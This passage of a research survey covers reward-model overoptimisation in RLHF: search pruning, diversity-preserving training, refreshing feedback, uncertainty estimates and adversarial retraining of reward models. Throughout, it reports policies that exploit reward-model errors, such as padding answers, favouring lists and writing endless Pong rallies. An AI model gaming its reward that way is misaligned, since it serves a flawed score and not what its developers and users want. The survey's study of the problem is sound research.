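Suppose there are three candidates for two places in the beam, two near-copies with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 and a quite different one with 0.70. With B = 0.5, the two near-copies have a total score of 1.79 and a penalty of 1.00, which leaves 0.79. The best copy and the different candidate get 1.60 − 0.71 = 0.89, so the low-scored candidate stays in the beam. The penalty is a form of pessimism about the scores, because it equals the largest total error the set could have if similar candidates have similar errors, and here it leads to more variety.

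In tests of two small language models on four benchmarks, the method was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons. The reported average gain of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search is relative, and much of it comes from contests with only 30 problems, where solving one more can double a low score. On the two larger benchmarks, scores changed by −0.2 to +4.4 points.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm takes a random walk over partial texts, sometimes adding a piece and sometimes erasing one, so it can undo a step that was scored too highly. In the long run, it produces complete texts with the right probabilities even if the scores of partial texts are somewhat wrong. The scores of complete texts must be right, however, so backtracking cannot correct for a reward model that overrates them.

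How much pruning hurts also depends on the scorer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search failed to beat best-of-N on 23 problems despite using more computation, and that scores became less reliable at later steps. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a scorer trained with a better method raised beam-search accuracy by 4.9 points over a standard scorer on two benchmarks. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) found that starting new branches from high-scoring partial solutions beat merely stopping low-scoring ones by 7.7 points on one competition. The evidence against trusting scores is therefore strongest for weak scorers, hard problems and large budgets.

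### Training without losing alternatives

Reinforcement learning can also eliminate low-scored candidates by making them so unlikely that the policy never generates them. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt from the policy and computes each one's advantage, which is roughly its reward minus the group's average. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

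Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, train the policy to match a whole distribution instead. Their target is the same exponential reweighting that a KL penalty produces, with the previous policy in place of the base policy, a response's advantage A in place of its score, and η in place of β:

new probability ∝ (old probability) · exp(A/η)

Training stops raising a response's probability once it reaches its target, even if the response's advantage is large. When η = 1, two responses with equal old probabilities and advantages of 1.0 and 0.9 should end up 52.5% to 47.5%.

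On a bandit problem with 50 options and three separate peaks in the advantage, LAD reproduced all three peaks, while GRPO put most of its probability on one option. GRPO had a KL penalty that made its ideal policy the same as LAD's, so the loss of variety came from the training process and not from the objective. On six mathematics benchmarks, training a 7-billion-parameter model with LAD instead of GRPO raised its average accuracy from 37.3% to 40.1%. It also raised the share of distinct four-word sequences in the model's answers to competition problems from 29% to 44%.

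These tests used automatic checks of correctness, which suit LAD well. All correct answers to a problem have the same advantage, so the target preserves their relative probabilities. A learned reward model would give equally good answers slightly different scores, and the differences would accumulate each time training updated the old probabilities. With η = 1, a constant gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 150 after 50 updates. LAD also does little to keep low-scored responses in the search. An advantage of −3 cuts a response's weight to 5% of its previous value in one update.

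An archive protects rare responses more directly. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) trained a model to write database queries. They first used MAP-Elites to collect correct queries that answer the same question in different ways, then trained the model using GRPO with a small added term that raises the probability of the archived queries. The model kept 62% of the base policy's correct strategies on the main benchmark, against 34% to 39% for four other methods. One of those four explicitly rewards differences in meaning between responses, but this general reward for variety still preserved fewer correct strategies than the archive did.

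The archive also preserved the ability to solve hard questions. Ordinary GRPO roughly doubled first-attempt accuracy, but the share of questions solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 73.6% to between 68% and 69%. With the archive, that share was 74.8%. However, a checker had confirmed every archived query. An archive that relied on a reward model would also keep responses that the model wrongly scores highly.

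### Wasted effort and false variety

Keeping low-scored candidates can waste much of the search. MAP-Elites builds on every occupied cell equally often, so if only 20 of 1,000 occupied cells lead to useful results, 98% of the effort is spent on the others. There may be enough computation for that, but there are rarely enough human judgments. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) reports that a wide beam can recover from early mistakes but wastes computation, and proposes pruning adaptively with a learned predictor. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, also recommends aggressive pruning to save computation, and names unreliable scores as the other main obstacle. Both proposals save effort by relying on a scorer again.

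Keeping a candidate also does not correct its score. If F has a cell to itself, it stays in the archive, but a developer who deploys the highest-scoring member will still choose B. Keeping F matters only if a judge looks at it or an altered copy of it scores well. An archive can give judges a varied set of candidates to examine, including some to which the reward model gives low scores with high confidence.

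A search can exploit a learned measure of difference just as it can exploit a learned reward. An empty cell accepts any candidate, however low its score, so if the measure places garbled text far from ordinary text, the search can fill many cells with different kinds of nonsense. In the maze results of Ding and colleagues, the measure made the opposite error and merged behaviours that differed. Fresh judgments reduced such errors in their robot-arm test, but collecting them requires more labelling.

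Using more features would separate more behaviours, but the number of cells grows quickly. With ten ranges per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. A developer with 10,000 candidates could fill at most 1% of those million cells, so nearly every new candidate would survive because its cell was empty.

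## Whether new feedback will arrive

The case for optimism depends on judges soon assessing whatever the search picks, while pessimism is meant for situations where people will rely on the pick before anyone has judged it. A developer therefore needs to know whether feedback will arrive before then, and how often what is learned from it will be used.

### What one trial is worth

Suppose a developer tries one of the candidates A, B and C on users, learns its true reward exactly, and then commits to whichever option looks best. If the developer tries B, the fallback is A, with a mean of 1.0. B has a 58% chance of beating that, and when it does, its true reward averages 1.88. The average reward in each later round is therefore

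0.58 · 1.88 + 0.42 · 1.0 = 1.51

If the developer tries C, the fallback is B, with a mean of 1.2. C has only a 35% chance of beating that, but when it does, its true reward averages 2.28, which gives

0.35 · 2.28 + 0.65 · 1.2 = 1.58

Trying C instead of B loses 0.6 in the first round and gains about 0.076 in each later one. Since 0.6 / 0.076 is 7.9, trying C is worthwhile only if the developer uses what it learns in about eight or more later rounds. The last row of the table shows the case of a frozen reward model, where the developer uses B throughout and learns nothing.

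| Plan | First round | Each later round | Total with 1 later round | Total with 20 | Total with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try A | 1.0 | 1.22 | 2.2 | 25.3 | 122.7 |
| Try B | 1.2 | 1.51 | 2.7 | 31.3 | 151.9 |
| Try C | 0.6 | 1.58 | 2.2 | 32.3 | 158.9 |
| Use B, learn nothing | 1.2 | 1.20 | 2.4 | 25.2 | 121.2 |

Over 100 later rounds, using B and learning from the results earns about 31 points more than using B without learning from them. Choosing the more informative candidate adds only 7 more. In this example at least, getting feedback matters much more than choosing which candidate to explore.

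Noisy feedback changes the break-even point only slightly. If the developer observes the true reward with an error whose standard deviation is 2, the later rewards fall to 1.30 after trying B and 1.37 after trying C, and trying C breaks even after nine rounds instead of eight. Delay has a larger effect. If the result takes 20 rounds to arrive, the developer will use B in the meantime under either plan, so trying C breaks even only after about 28 rounds. If the developer replaces the base policy after five rounds and what they learned about C doesn't apply to the new one, trying C never breaks even.

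Christiano and colleagues wrote that the ideal way to choose questions for judges is this kind of calculation, which estimates the expected value of the information in an answer. They used their disagreement rule as a crude substitute.

### Frozen reward models in games

Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when feedback stops. They removed one part of their system at a time, using 700 scripted comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The version whose reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training performed poorly. As the agent changes, it reaches situations that the early clips did not include, so the model captures only part of the true reward. The endless Pong rallies came from this test. In their full system, the rate of new comparisons fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so each doubling of the training time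 added roughly the same number of labels.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a harsher test. They trained agents on nine games with human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. A script with access to the game score labelled most of the comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

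The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, even though its reward model had already learned from every comparison. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. A plausible reason is that the comparisons covered the first agent's route through the game, and the new agent took a different one.

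Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited errors in the reward model only when feedback was frozen. With continuing feedback, the game score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but the agents recovered. The researchers picked clips for comparison at random because picking by ensemble disagreement had not helped. Updating the reward model was therefore enough to protect these agents, without any bonus for uncertainty.

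Human annotators who gave fresh labels tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

### Fresh samples without fresh judgments

Research on language models often uses "online" in a weaker sense. The policy generates new responses during training, but a fixed model evaluates them, so training collects no new information about people's preferences.

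Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training on four datasets of summaries and conversations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. In place of human judges, a preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled a set of comparisons. The offline method trained the policy directly on those comparisons. The online method used them to train a preference model with 770 million parameters, which then judged pairs of responses the policy had just generated. Both methods used the IPO loss function.

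Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Both methods started from the same comparisons, so extra feedback cannot explain the gap. To test whether the online method did better because it saw a wider range of responses, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. This did little better than ordinary offline training, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did no harm. Offline training also gave poor results on pairs written by the finished online policies, even though these responses were much better than the original ones. A policy seems to learn most from judgments on what it is currently likely to write.

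Under both methods, however, the true win rate rose and then fell, and the fixed preference model became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from those the model was trained on.

Dong and colleagues also used a fixed reward model as the judge. Their base policy scored 10.2 on AlpacaEval. Offline DPO raised this to 22.5, and three rounds of DPO on the policy's own fresh responses raised it to 31.3. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on preferences between its own outputs. When it trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's outputs instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative.

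Part of the apparent benefit of new feedback therefore comes from new samples, which a developer can get without paying judges.

### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the stronger kind of refreshing, in which the judge's labels are also new. In each of four rounds, the latest policy (410 million parameters) wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model (7 billion parameters) labelled them. The researchers then trained a new small reward model and optimised a policy against it with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They varied what carried over from one round to the next.

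| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference with small models; with larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to pooling all the comparisons |
| Policy | Restart from the base policy, continue from the last policy, or blend the two | Restarting was the most reliable |

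In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy stayed above zero at the same distance, even when the reward model used only the latest comparisons and so had no more data than in the first round. Fresh comparisons therefore help even when the total doesn't grow. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds helped further, as expected from Gao and colleagues' finding that larger datasets raise the peak gold score. None of the methods collected all four rounds' labels at once on the base policy's responses, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain from pooling would have come from a single large collection.

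Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the gold score still declined slightly during the fourth. Most methods gained little after the third round.

A better reward model also failed to correct a policy that had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted each round improved every time, even though the comparisons were chosen in the same way. The continued policies had lost much of their randomness, so they produced few alternatives for the new reward model to reinforce. When the last policy was blended with its own starting point, results improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

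Dong and colleagues, by contrast, continued from the last policy without losing performance, and halved their training time. They used a much stronger penalty, β = 0.1, and kept measuring drift from the original base policy. Continuing seems safe as long as no round moves the policy too far.

The search budget can still matter when new feedback arrives, because the reward model is frozen between refreshes and a search can exploit it just as it would in a single round. Asghari and colleagues refreshed the model every 64 labels in the online arms of their four-way comparison, and still needed an adjustment to stop the win rate from collapsing.

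### When retraining entrenches an error

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes conditions under which retraining fails to correct the errors that the policy exploits. The policy generates the data for the next reward model, so it influences which errors that model makes. If the reward model is too small to represent the true reward, lowering its score for one bad response can raise its scores for other responses, and the policy then shifts toward those.

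In their simulation, a policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, where the true reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small network trained on the 50 most recent points. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, even though the feedback was correct throughout. Larger reward models could substantially reduce the problem. The simulation also discarded old data and never restarted the policy, the two practices that did worst in Wolf and colleagues' tests.

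Gauthier and colleagues propose adding a correction to the score. With c for its strength, the corrected score in the simplest version is

r̂(y) − c · (r̂(y) − r(y)) · (squared length of the gradient of r̂(y) with respect to the model's weights)

The correction lowers the score of an overrated response and raises the score of an underrated one. It is larger when training on the response would change its score more. A developer does not know the true reward r(y), so a second version of the correction uses the last update to estimate the error. If retraining has just cut a response's score from 3.0 to 2.5, this version treats the response as probably still overrated.

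They tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another language model as the judge. On 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the version that consulted the judge about each candidate beat ordinary retraining 440 times and lost 256 times. The practical version won 242 times, lost 201 and tied 374. Most of the gain required information that a developer would not have. The test retrained only the top layer of the reward model, which left little room to correct its errors, so the result may not carry over to reward models that are retrained in full.

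### Slow, costly and late labels

Labels for short game clips were cheap in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Judging a research plan takes an expert far longer than comparing two clips.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to refresh a reward model when expert judgments are scarce. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment, using a stronger AI model as the expert. The reward model was each policy's own starting model, given grading instructions. They measured success as a share of the improvement achieved by training directly on the expert's scores.

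In their first approach, Ye and Benton trained until a small sample of expert scores showed a decline, then rewrote the grading instructions using the expert's comments. This recovered up to 35% of the possible improvement with 30 to 50 times fewer expert judgments. Nearly all of the gain came from the first set of instructions rather than later revisions. For the experiment plans, the approach did no better than training on the original instructions and stopping in time, which recovered 39%. They used most of the expert judgments to detect overoptimisation and choose between sets of instructions. They thought the monitoring was worthwhile because they, too, found an overoptimised policy hard to repair.

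In their second approach, they retrained the reward model at fixed intervals to reproduce the expert's full written assessments. This recovered all the possible improvement with 3 times fewer expert judgments for stories and 10 times fewer for experiment plans. Reward models trained only on the expert's numerical scores went wrong sooner. In the first approach, asking about the outputs with the most variable grades was no better than asking about random ones. When judgments are expensive, a developer may do better to get more information from each one than to choose the examples cleverly.

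Some developers cannot get new labels on schedule. *StalePO* (2026) describes translation services that process millions of text segments a month and cannot afford a new round of human corrections every time they change the model. The old corrections are worse than the new model's translations in most respects but better in a few. They can still help with those few weaknesses, but a model that imitated them in every respect would get worse. They also contain no judgments on the new kinds of output the new model produces, so they cannot guide a search for such output.

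Labels can also come too late because the trial does the damage. C has a 1.2% chance of a true reward below −3. If a response that bad did 50 points of additional harm to the user who received it, trying C would lower the average reward by another 0.61, and what the search learned would have to stay useful for about 16 rounds instead of eight to make up for the loss. If the harm were irreversible and large enough, no number of later rounds would make up for it. A pessimistic search is then reasonable even though feedback will arrive. Pessimism is also reasonable for an AI agent that can send payments or delete files, unless someone judges its proposed action before it acts.

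### Exploring in one place and deploying in another

If users get B while a paid judge evaluates C, the first round yields 1.2 and each later round yields 1.58. Ignoring the price of the label, this beats every plan in the table from the second round on.

A more cautious developer could use the optimistic score to decide what to judge and the pessimistic score to decide what to deploy. With β = 1, the developer would send C to the judge and deploy A to users. Suppose further judgments moved C's estimate to 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. C's pessimistic score would then be 1.88, compared with A's 0.98, so the developer would deploy C. If the judgments moved the estimate to 0.2 instead, the developer would never have deployed C to users.

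Dong and colleagues describe a theoretical algorithm that splits the work in a similar way between two policies. The main policy maximises the current reward estimate under the usual KL penalty. The second, which they call the enhancer, explores. It looks for the policy about which the comparisons so far are least informative relative to the main one. The measure of uncertainty, U, is nearly the same expression that AdvPO subtracts as a penalty. The enhancer π′ must also stay within

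β · (KL divergence between π′ and the main policy) ≤ U(π′, main policy)

so it may move further away only where there is more to learn. Judges compare responses from the two policies, and the developer refits the reward model. If rewards are linear in d known features, about d rounds of d/ε² comparisons each are enough, leaving out logarithms, for at least one of the main policies to come within ε of the best penalised reward. Because the theorem doesn't identify which one, the developer chooses among them on a validation set. The enhancer is never a candidate for deployment.

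U has no simple formula for a large network, so developers use methods that take less computation to make the second policy differ from the first. According to Dong and colleagues, Anthropic compared responses from different stages of training, and Meta varied the randomness of sampling for Llama 2.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at Meta that went through 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed only 70-billion-parameter models, but also trained 405-billion-parameter models to write candidate responses for the training data. In each round, Meta collected new conversations and new comparisons from annotators, and trained new reward models. A new version had to pass safety tests, and then about 10% of users tried it for a week while a similar group kept the old one.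 Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much they used them. Engagement is Meta's goal, and may differ from what is good for users.

The exception was version 12. The reward model preferred it to its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, the number of people engaging hardly changed, and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the search had gone beyond the region where the reward model was reliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 65% corresponds to a lead of about 0.6 points, so the rule allows only a small amount of search in each round.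 The next three versions followed the rule and raised engagement again, though the threshold is only a rough guide because it is based mainly on one failure.

Version 12 also shows that exploration cannot always be separated from deployment. Its low score on internal prompts was a warning, but only the live test measured what Meta was trying to improve. When the true reward depends on how people respond over days of use, a paid judge cannot observe it in advance, so some users have to try a policy that may turn out to be worse.

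## Whether the model knows where it is wrong

Feedback corrects a reward model fastest when judges see the responses it scores wrongly. Pessimistic penalties, optimistic bonuses and rules that choose comparisons by variance all rely on an uncertainty estimate to identify those responses. Developers usually derive that estimate from the same comparisons they used to train the reward model, so a flaw in the comparisons can distort both the scores and the uncertainty estimate.

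### Four ways to estimate the uncertainty

An ensemble of separately trained reward models gives several scores for each response, and their standard deviation serves as the estimate. The scores need a common zero point first. The Bradley–Terry model fixes only differences, so two members could agree on every comparison while one scores everything 5 points higher. Their standard deviation would then be 3.5, although they disagree about nothing that matters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small multiple of

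(r̂(x, y₁) + r̂(x, y₂))²

to the loss for each comparison, which pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero.

Training and running several large models is expensive, so many developers attach small heads to one shared network, as Asghari and colleagues did with 100 heads. All the heads receive the same internal representation of a response. If that representation is identical for a correct proof and one with a subtle mistake, each head gives both proofs the same score, so the heads can't disagree about which is better. LoRA ensembles and dropout both let more of the network vary. LoRA ensembles train a separate small set of adjustments to the network's layers for each member. Dropout switches off random units each time the network scores the response, perhaps 20 times.

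A Bayesian last layer has one head and, like AdvPO, treats the weights on a response's embedding as uncertain. The developer keeps a normal distribution over the weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well, which gives each score a standard deviation of the same form as AdvPO's penalty.

This estimate covers uncertainty about the weights but not about whether a weighted sum is the right formula. Suppose length is the only feature, and comparisons between answers of up to 300 words give it a weight of 0.5 points per hundred words, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An answer of 2,000 words then scores 10, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its uncertainty is ten times that of a 200-word answer, but so is its score, and subtracting five standard deviations still leaves 8 points. The calculation would give the same result even if readers lost patience after 300 words.

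Quantile prediction uses numerical ratings to train the network to predict several percentiles of the ratings that a response might get. A wide gap between the percentiles signals uncertainty. For the 90th percentile, the training loss is 0.9 for each point by which the prediction falls short of a rating and 0.1 for each point by which it overshoots. This loss is lowest on average when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. But the gap can also be wide because judges disagree. If half of them love a joke and half hate it, the gap stays wide even after a million ratings, and an optimistic search would keep trying the joke although there was nothing left to learn.

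### Tests of calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors are as frequent and as large as it implies. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four designs: 20 small heads, eight LoRA members, dropout with 20 repetitions, and a Bayesian last layer. The researchers trained each design on up to three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons with known answers.

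One measure groups the predicted probabilities into bins. If the model gives an average probability of 80% in one bin and the predicted response wins 73% of the time, the error in that bin is 7 points. The average error was usually below 10 points. A second measure checks the upper and lower limits on each probability, and its average error was usually below 4 points. This lower figure can mislead, because the second measure counts an error only when the truth falls outside the limits, so a model that always gave limits of 0% and 100% would have no error.

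*RewardUQ* therefore adds a score that rewards confidence when the model is right. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, the score is

(confident and correct) / (T + 0.2F) − (confident and incorrect) / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, 400 of them confidently, and is confident in 40 of its 200 mistakes. It scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

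The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the small heads on one of the datasets. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Designs that depend on a fixed embedding did much better when they started from a model trained on about 26 million comparisons than from a general language model. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They left policy training out of the tests to isolate the quality of the estimates, so the results describe ordinary responses, not the unusual ones a search would select.

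Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, combine quantile prediction with a correction called conformal calibration. For each response, the predicted percentiles divide the range of ratings into bands of equal probability. For each held-out response, the researchers take the narrowest single band, then the narrowest block of two adjacent bands, and so on until the block includes the actual rating. They then choose the number of bands that covers 90% of held-out ratings, and use the narrowest block of that many bands as the interval for each new response. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each method's predictions explain on the half of the test data where the method is most confident.

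| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 36% | 56% | 85% |
| Dropout | 37% | 61% | 86% |
| Ensemble | 40% | 63% | 88% |
| Best rival method | 53% | 77% | 96% |
| Quantiles with conformal calibration | 54% | 79% | 99% |

In these figures, each method supplies its own predictions as well as its own confidence, so a more accurate predictor scores higher even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes. The results also do not include how often the intervals contain the true rating, which would test calibration directly.

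The 90% guarantee applies to new responses from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and a search changes that distribution. Best-of-100 returns a response from roughly the top 1% by score. The guarantee would still hold if the intervals missed every response in that 1%, because it allows them to miss 10% of responses overall. A second theorem establishes coverage for nearly every individual response, but it assumes that the network has come close to learning the true distribution of ratings.

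Pan and colleagues want to use the intervals during GRPO training to shrink each response's advantage, as the remedy for the optimiser's curse does, but with a separate error for each response. In their example, a request for a brief tip gets a concise answer that scores 8 and a padded one that scores 20. The group's average is 9, so ordinary GRPO would make the concise answer less likely. The correction helps only if the interval for the padded answer is wide. They report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments include no policy training, and they name distribution shift as a risk.

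The labels may cause part of the difficulty. Hahami and colleagues point out that a judge who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same label. They suggest recording the judge's confidence and training on the squared difference between the model's predicted probability and the judge's stated one.

### Different fine-tuning or different pretraining

Disagreement within an ensemble is useful only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested where the differences come from. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, with a different seed each time, which made 25 reward models per task and size.

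The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, but a search revealed differences between them. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave was 2.21 points higher than for a single sample. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning would therefore reveal less than half as much of the overstatement as one that varies the pretraining.

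The researchers built ensembles of five reward models of each kind and averaged their scores. The table gives the share of best-of-64 summaries that a larger reward model scored above the base policy's summaries.

| Parameters per reward model | Single model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
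| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Averaging produced most of these gains. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with the smallest models, but made no difference or did slightly worse with the larger ones.

Reinforcement learning optimized harder against the reward models. On a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty from β = 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score that the larger model gave the policy. The score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when the policy was trained on a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with five that shared their pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with five that were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining prevented most of the drop but not all of it, a less favourable result than Coste and colleagues got with synthetic labels.

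### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for patterns that the policies had learned in training. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dialogue data were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error. Policies trained on individual reward models from the ensemble showed the same tendencies. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

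Suppose we add a long, padded answer G to A, B and C. Its true reward is −1, but every ensemble member scores long answers too highly, so its mean score is 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 1, the pessimistic penalty is only 0.005. G still scores 2.50, compared with 0.98 for A, so the pessimistic rule deploys G. The optimistic bonus is just as small. A rule that picks the pair with the most variable prediction would still choose B and C, because the variance is 0.089 for that pair and only 0.001 for G and A.

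An optimistic or greedy search would try G anyway because of its high score. If an accurate judge then compares G with A, the judge will prefer A 88% of the time, whereas the model predicted 18%. Ordinary feedback on the search's outputs can therefore correct a shared overestimate without using the uncertainty estimate. A shared underestimate, like the one that could hide candidate F, is harder to find.

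Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble of n randomly drawn reward models grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their average score approaches that of a policy trained on the average score of all such models, at a rate of 1/√n. If each member's error is one point of shared bias plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging five members cuts the noise to 0.45 and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.1, but the bias stays at one point. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, that bias multiplies a response's probability relative to correctly scored responses by 22,000.

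### Too few comparisons, the wrong model or mistaken judges

Whether exploration helps depends on why the reward model is wrong. If the model has seen too few comparisons of some kind of response, collecting more will correct it. Uncertainty estimates describe this case best.

More comparisons do not help a model that cannot represent the true reward, such as the earlier one that can only multiply length by a constant. Suppose answers of 100, 300 and 500 words have true rewards of 0, 2 and 0. Judges then prefer the medium answer to either of the others 88% of the time. If both comparisons are equally common, the best constant is zero, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. After a million comparisons, the ensemble members all agree on zero, so their disagreement has vanished, but the error has not shrunk. The error is still visible when the model's predictions of 50% are checked against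 the judges' 88%, and correcting it requires a more flexible model.

Even this check fails when judges are consistently mistaken. Suppose a correct answer has a true reward of 0.5 and a confident wrong one has 0, but judges overrate the wrong answer by a full point. They will prefer it 62% of the time. After ten comparisons with typical results, the estimated gap is 0.5 in favour of the wrong answer with a standard deviation of 0.65, which leaves a 22% chance that the correct one is better. After 1,000 comparisons the standard deviation is 0.065, so practically no uncertainty remains and the pessimistic penalty disappears. Exploration has reduced the uncertainty without correcting the judges' mistake, and every calibration measure that uses the same judges' answers will have improved. Random errors by judges do much less harm because they average out.

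A result from Eisenstein and colleagues shows how errors in shared data can go undetected. They scored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. A separate language model that had not seen those comparisons found more cases than the larger reward model did in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse. This does not prove that the judges who labeled the comparisons were wrong, since the larger model and the ensembles could have learned the same false pattern from accurate labels. Finding the judges' errors requires evidence from outside their judgments, such as an answer key or the live test that exposed version 12 of Meta's chat model.

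### Searching for errors on purpose

Some researchers look for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, then train on them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for responses that one reward model scores highly but on which a second model strongly disagrees with it. The method assumes that these responses are bad, pairs each with an ordinary response of above-average score, and labels the ordinary one as preferred. The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer found such responses. This is good evidence that the two models had stopped disagreeing about high-scoring text, but a search that requires disagreement would miss G.

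REFORM, the method Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, does not need disagreement. It starts with a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it chooses, from the policy's five most likely tokens, the one that gives the text so far the lowest reward, with an extra term to keep the writing fluent. The result should be a good response with a low score. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on the same comparisons with winners and losers swapped, and picks the tokens that raise the reward.

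In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers and profit from the panic. The reward model gives two explanations of how to do it scores of 3.3 and 2.1, and gives −1.2 to a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals. REFORM would add a comparison that ranks the refusal above the lower-scoring explanation.

Pathmanathan and Huang generated such responses for the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model fitted best, because earlier work had found these comparisons especially influential. This enlarged the two datasets by about 10%. Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the retrained models on responses altered by padding, repetition, misspelling or capital letters. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the original reward model, although capital letters were a partial exception. A rival method that recombines existing responses was less robust and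 used about seven times as much data.

Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 comparisons, so the drops amount to about three and nine comparisons, small enough to be chance. The model had to be retrained from scratch. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the existing model on only the new comparisons, its accuracy on the second dataset dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Policies trained on the retrained model wrote slightly less harmful responses, with similar readability.

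As Pathmanathan and Huang ran it, REFORM is not really exploration, because no judge sees the new responses. The policy that writes each response also determines its label, and that policy learned from the original comparisons. Two outside language models checked how well the responses matched their labels, but the method collects no new information about what people want. If the original judges were mistaken, the policy trained on their preferences will tend to repeat the mistake, and REFORM will train the reward model on it again.

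The search could explore better if people judged the responses it finds, which Pathmanathan and Huang recommend to make the labels more reliable. Judges would then see high-scoring responses that may be bad even when every reward model agrees on them, as well as promising responses with low scores. The search would still cover only part of the problem. Allowing ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more overrated responses but made the text less readable, and Pathmanathan and Huang doubt that any search through text can find every failure.

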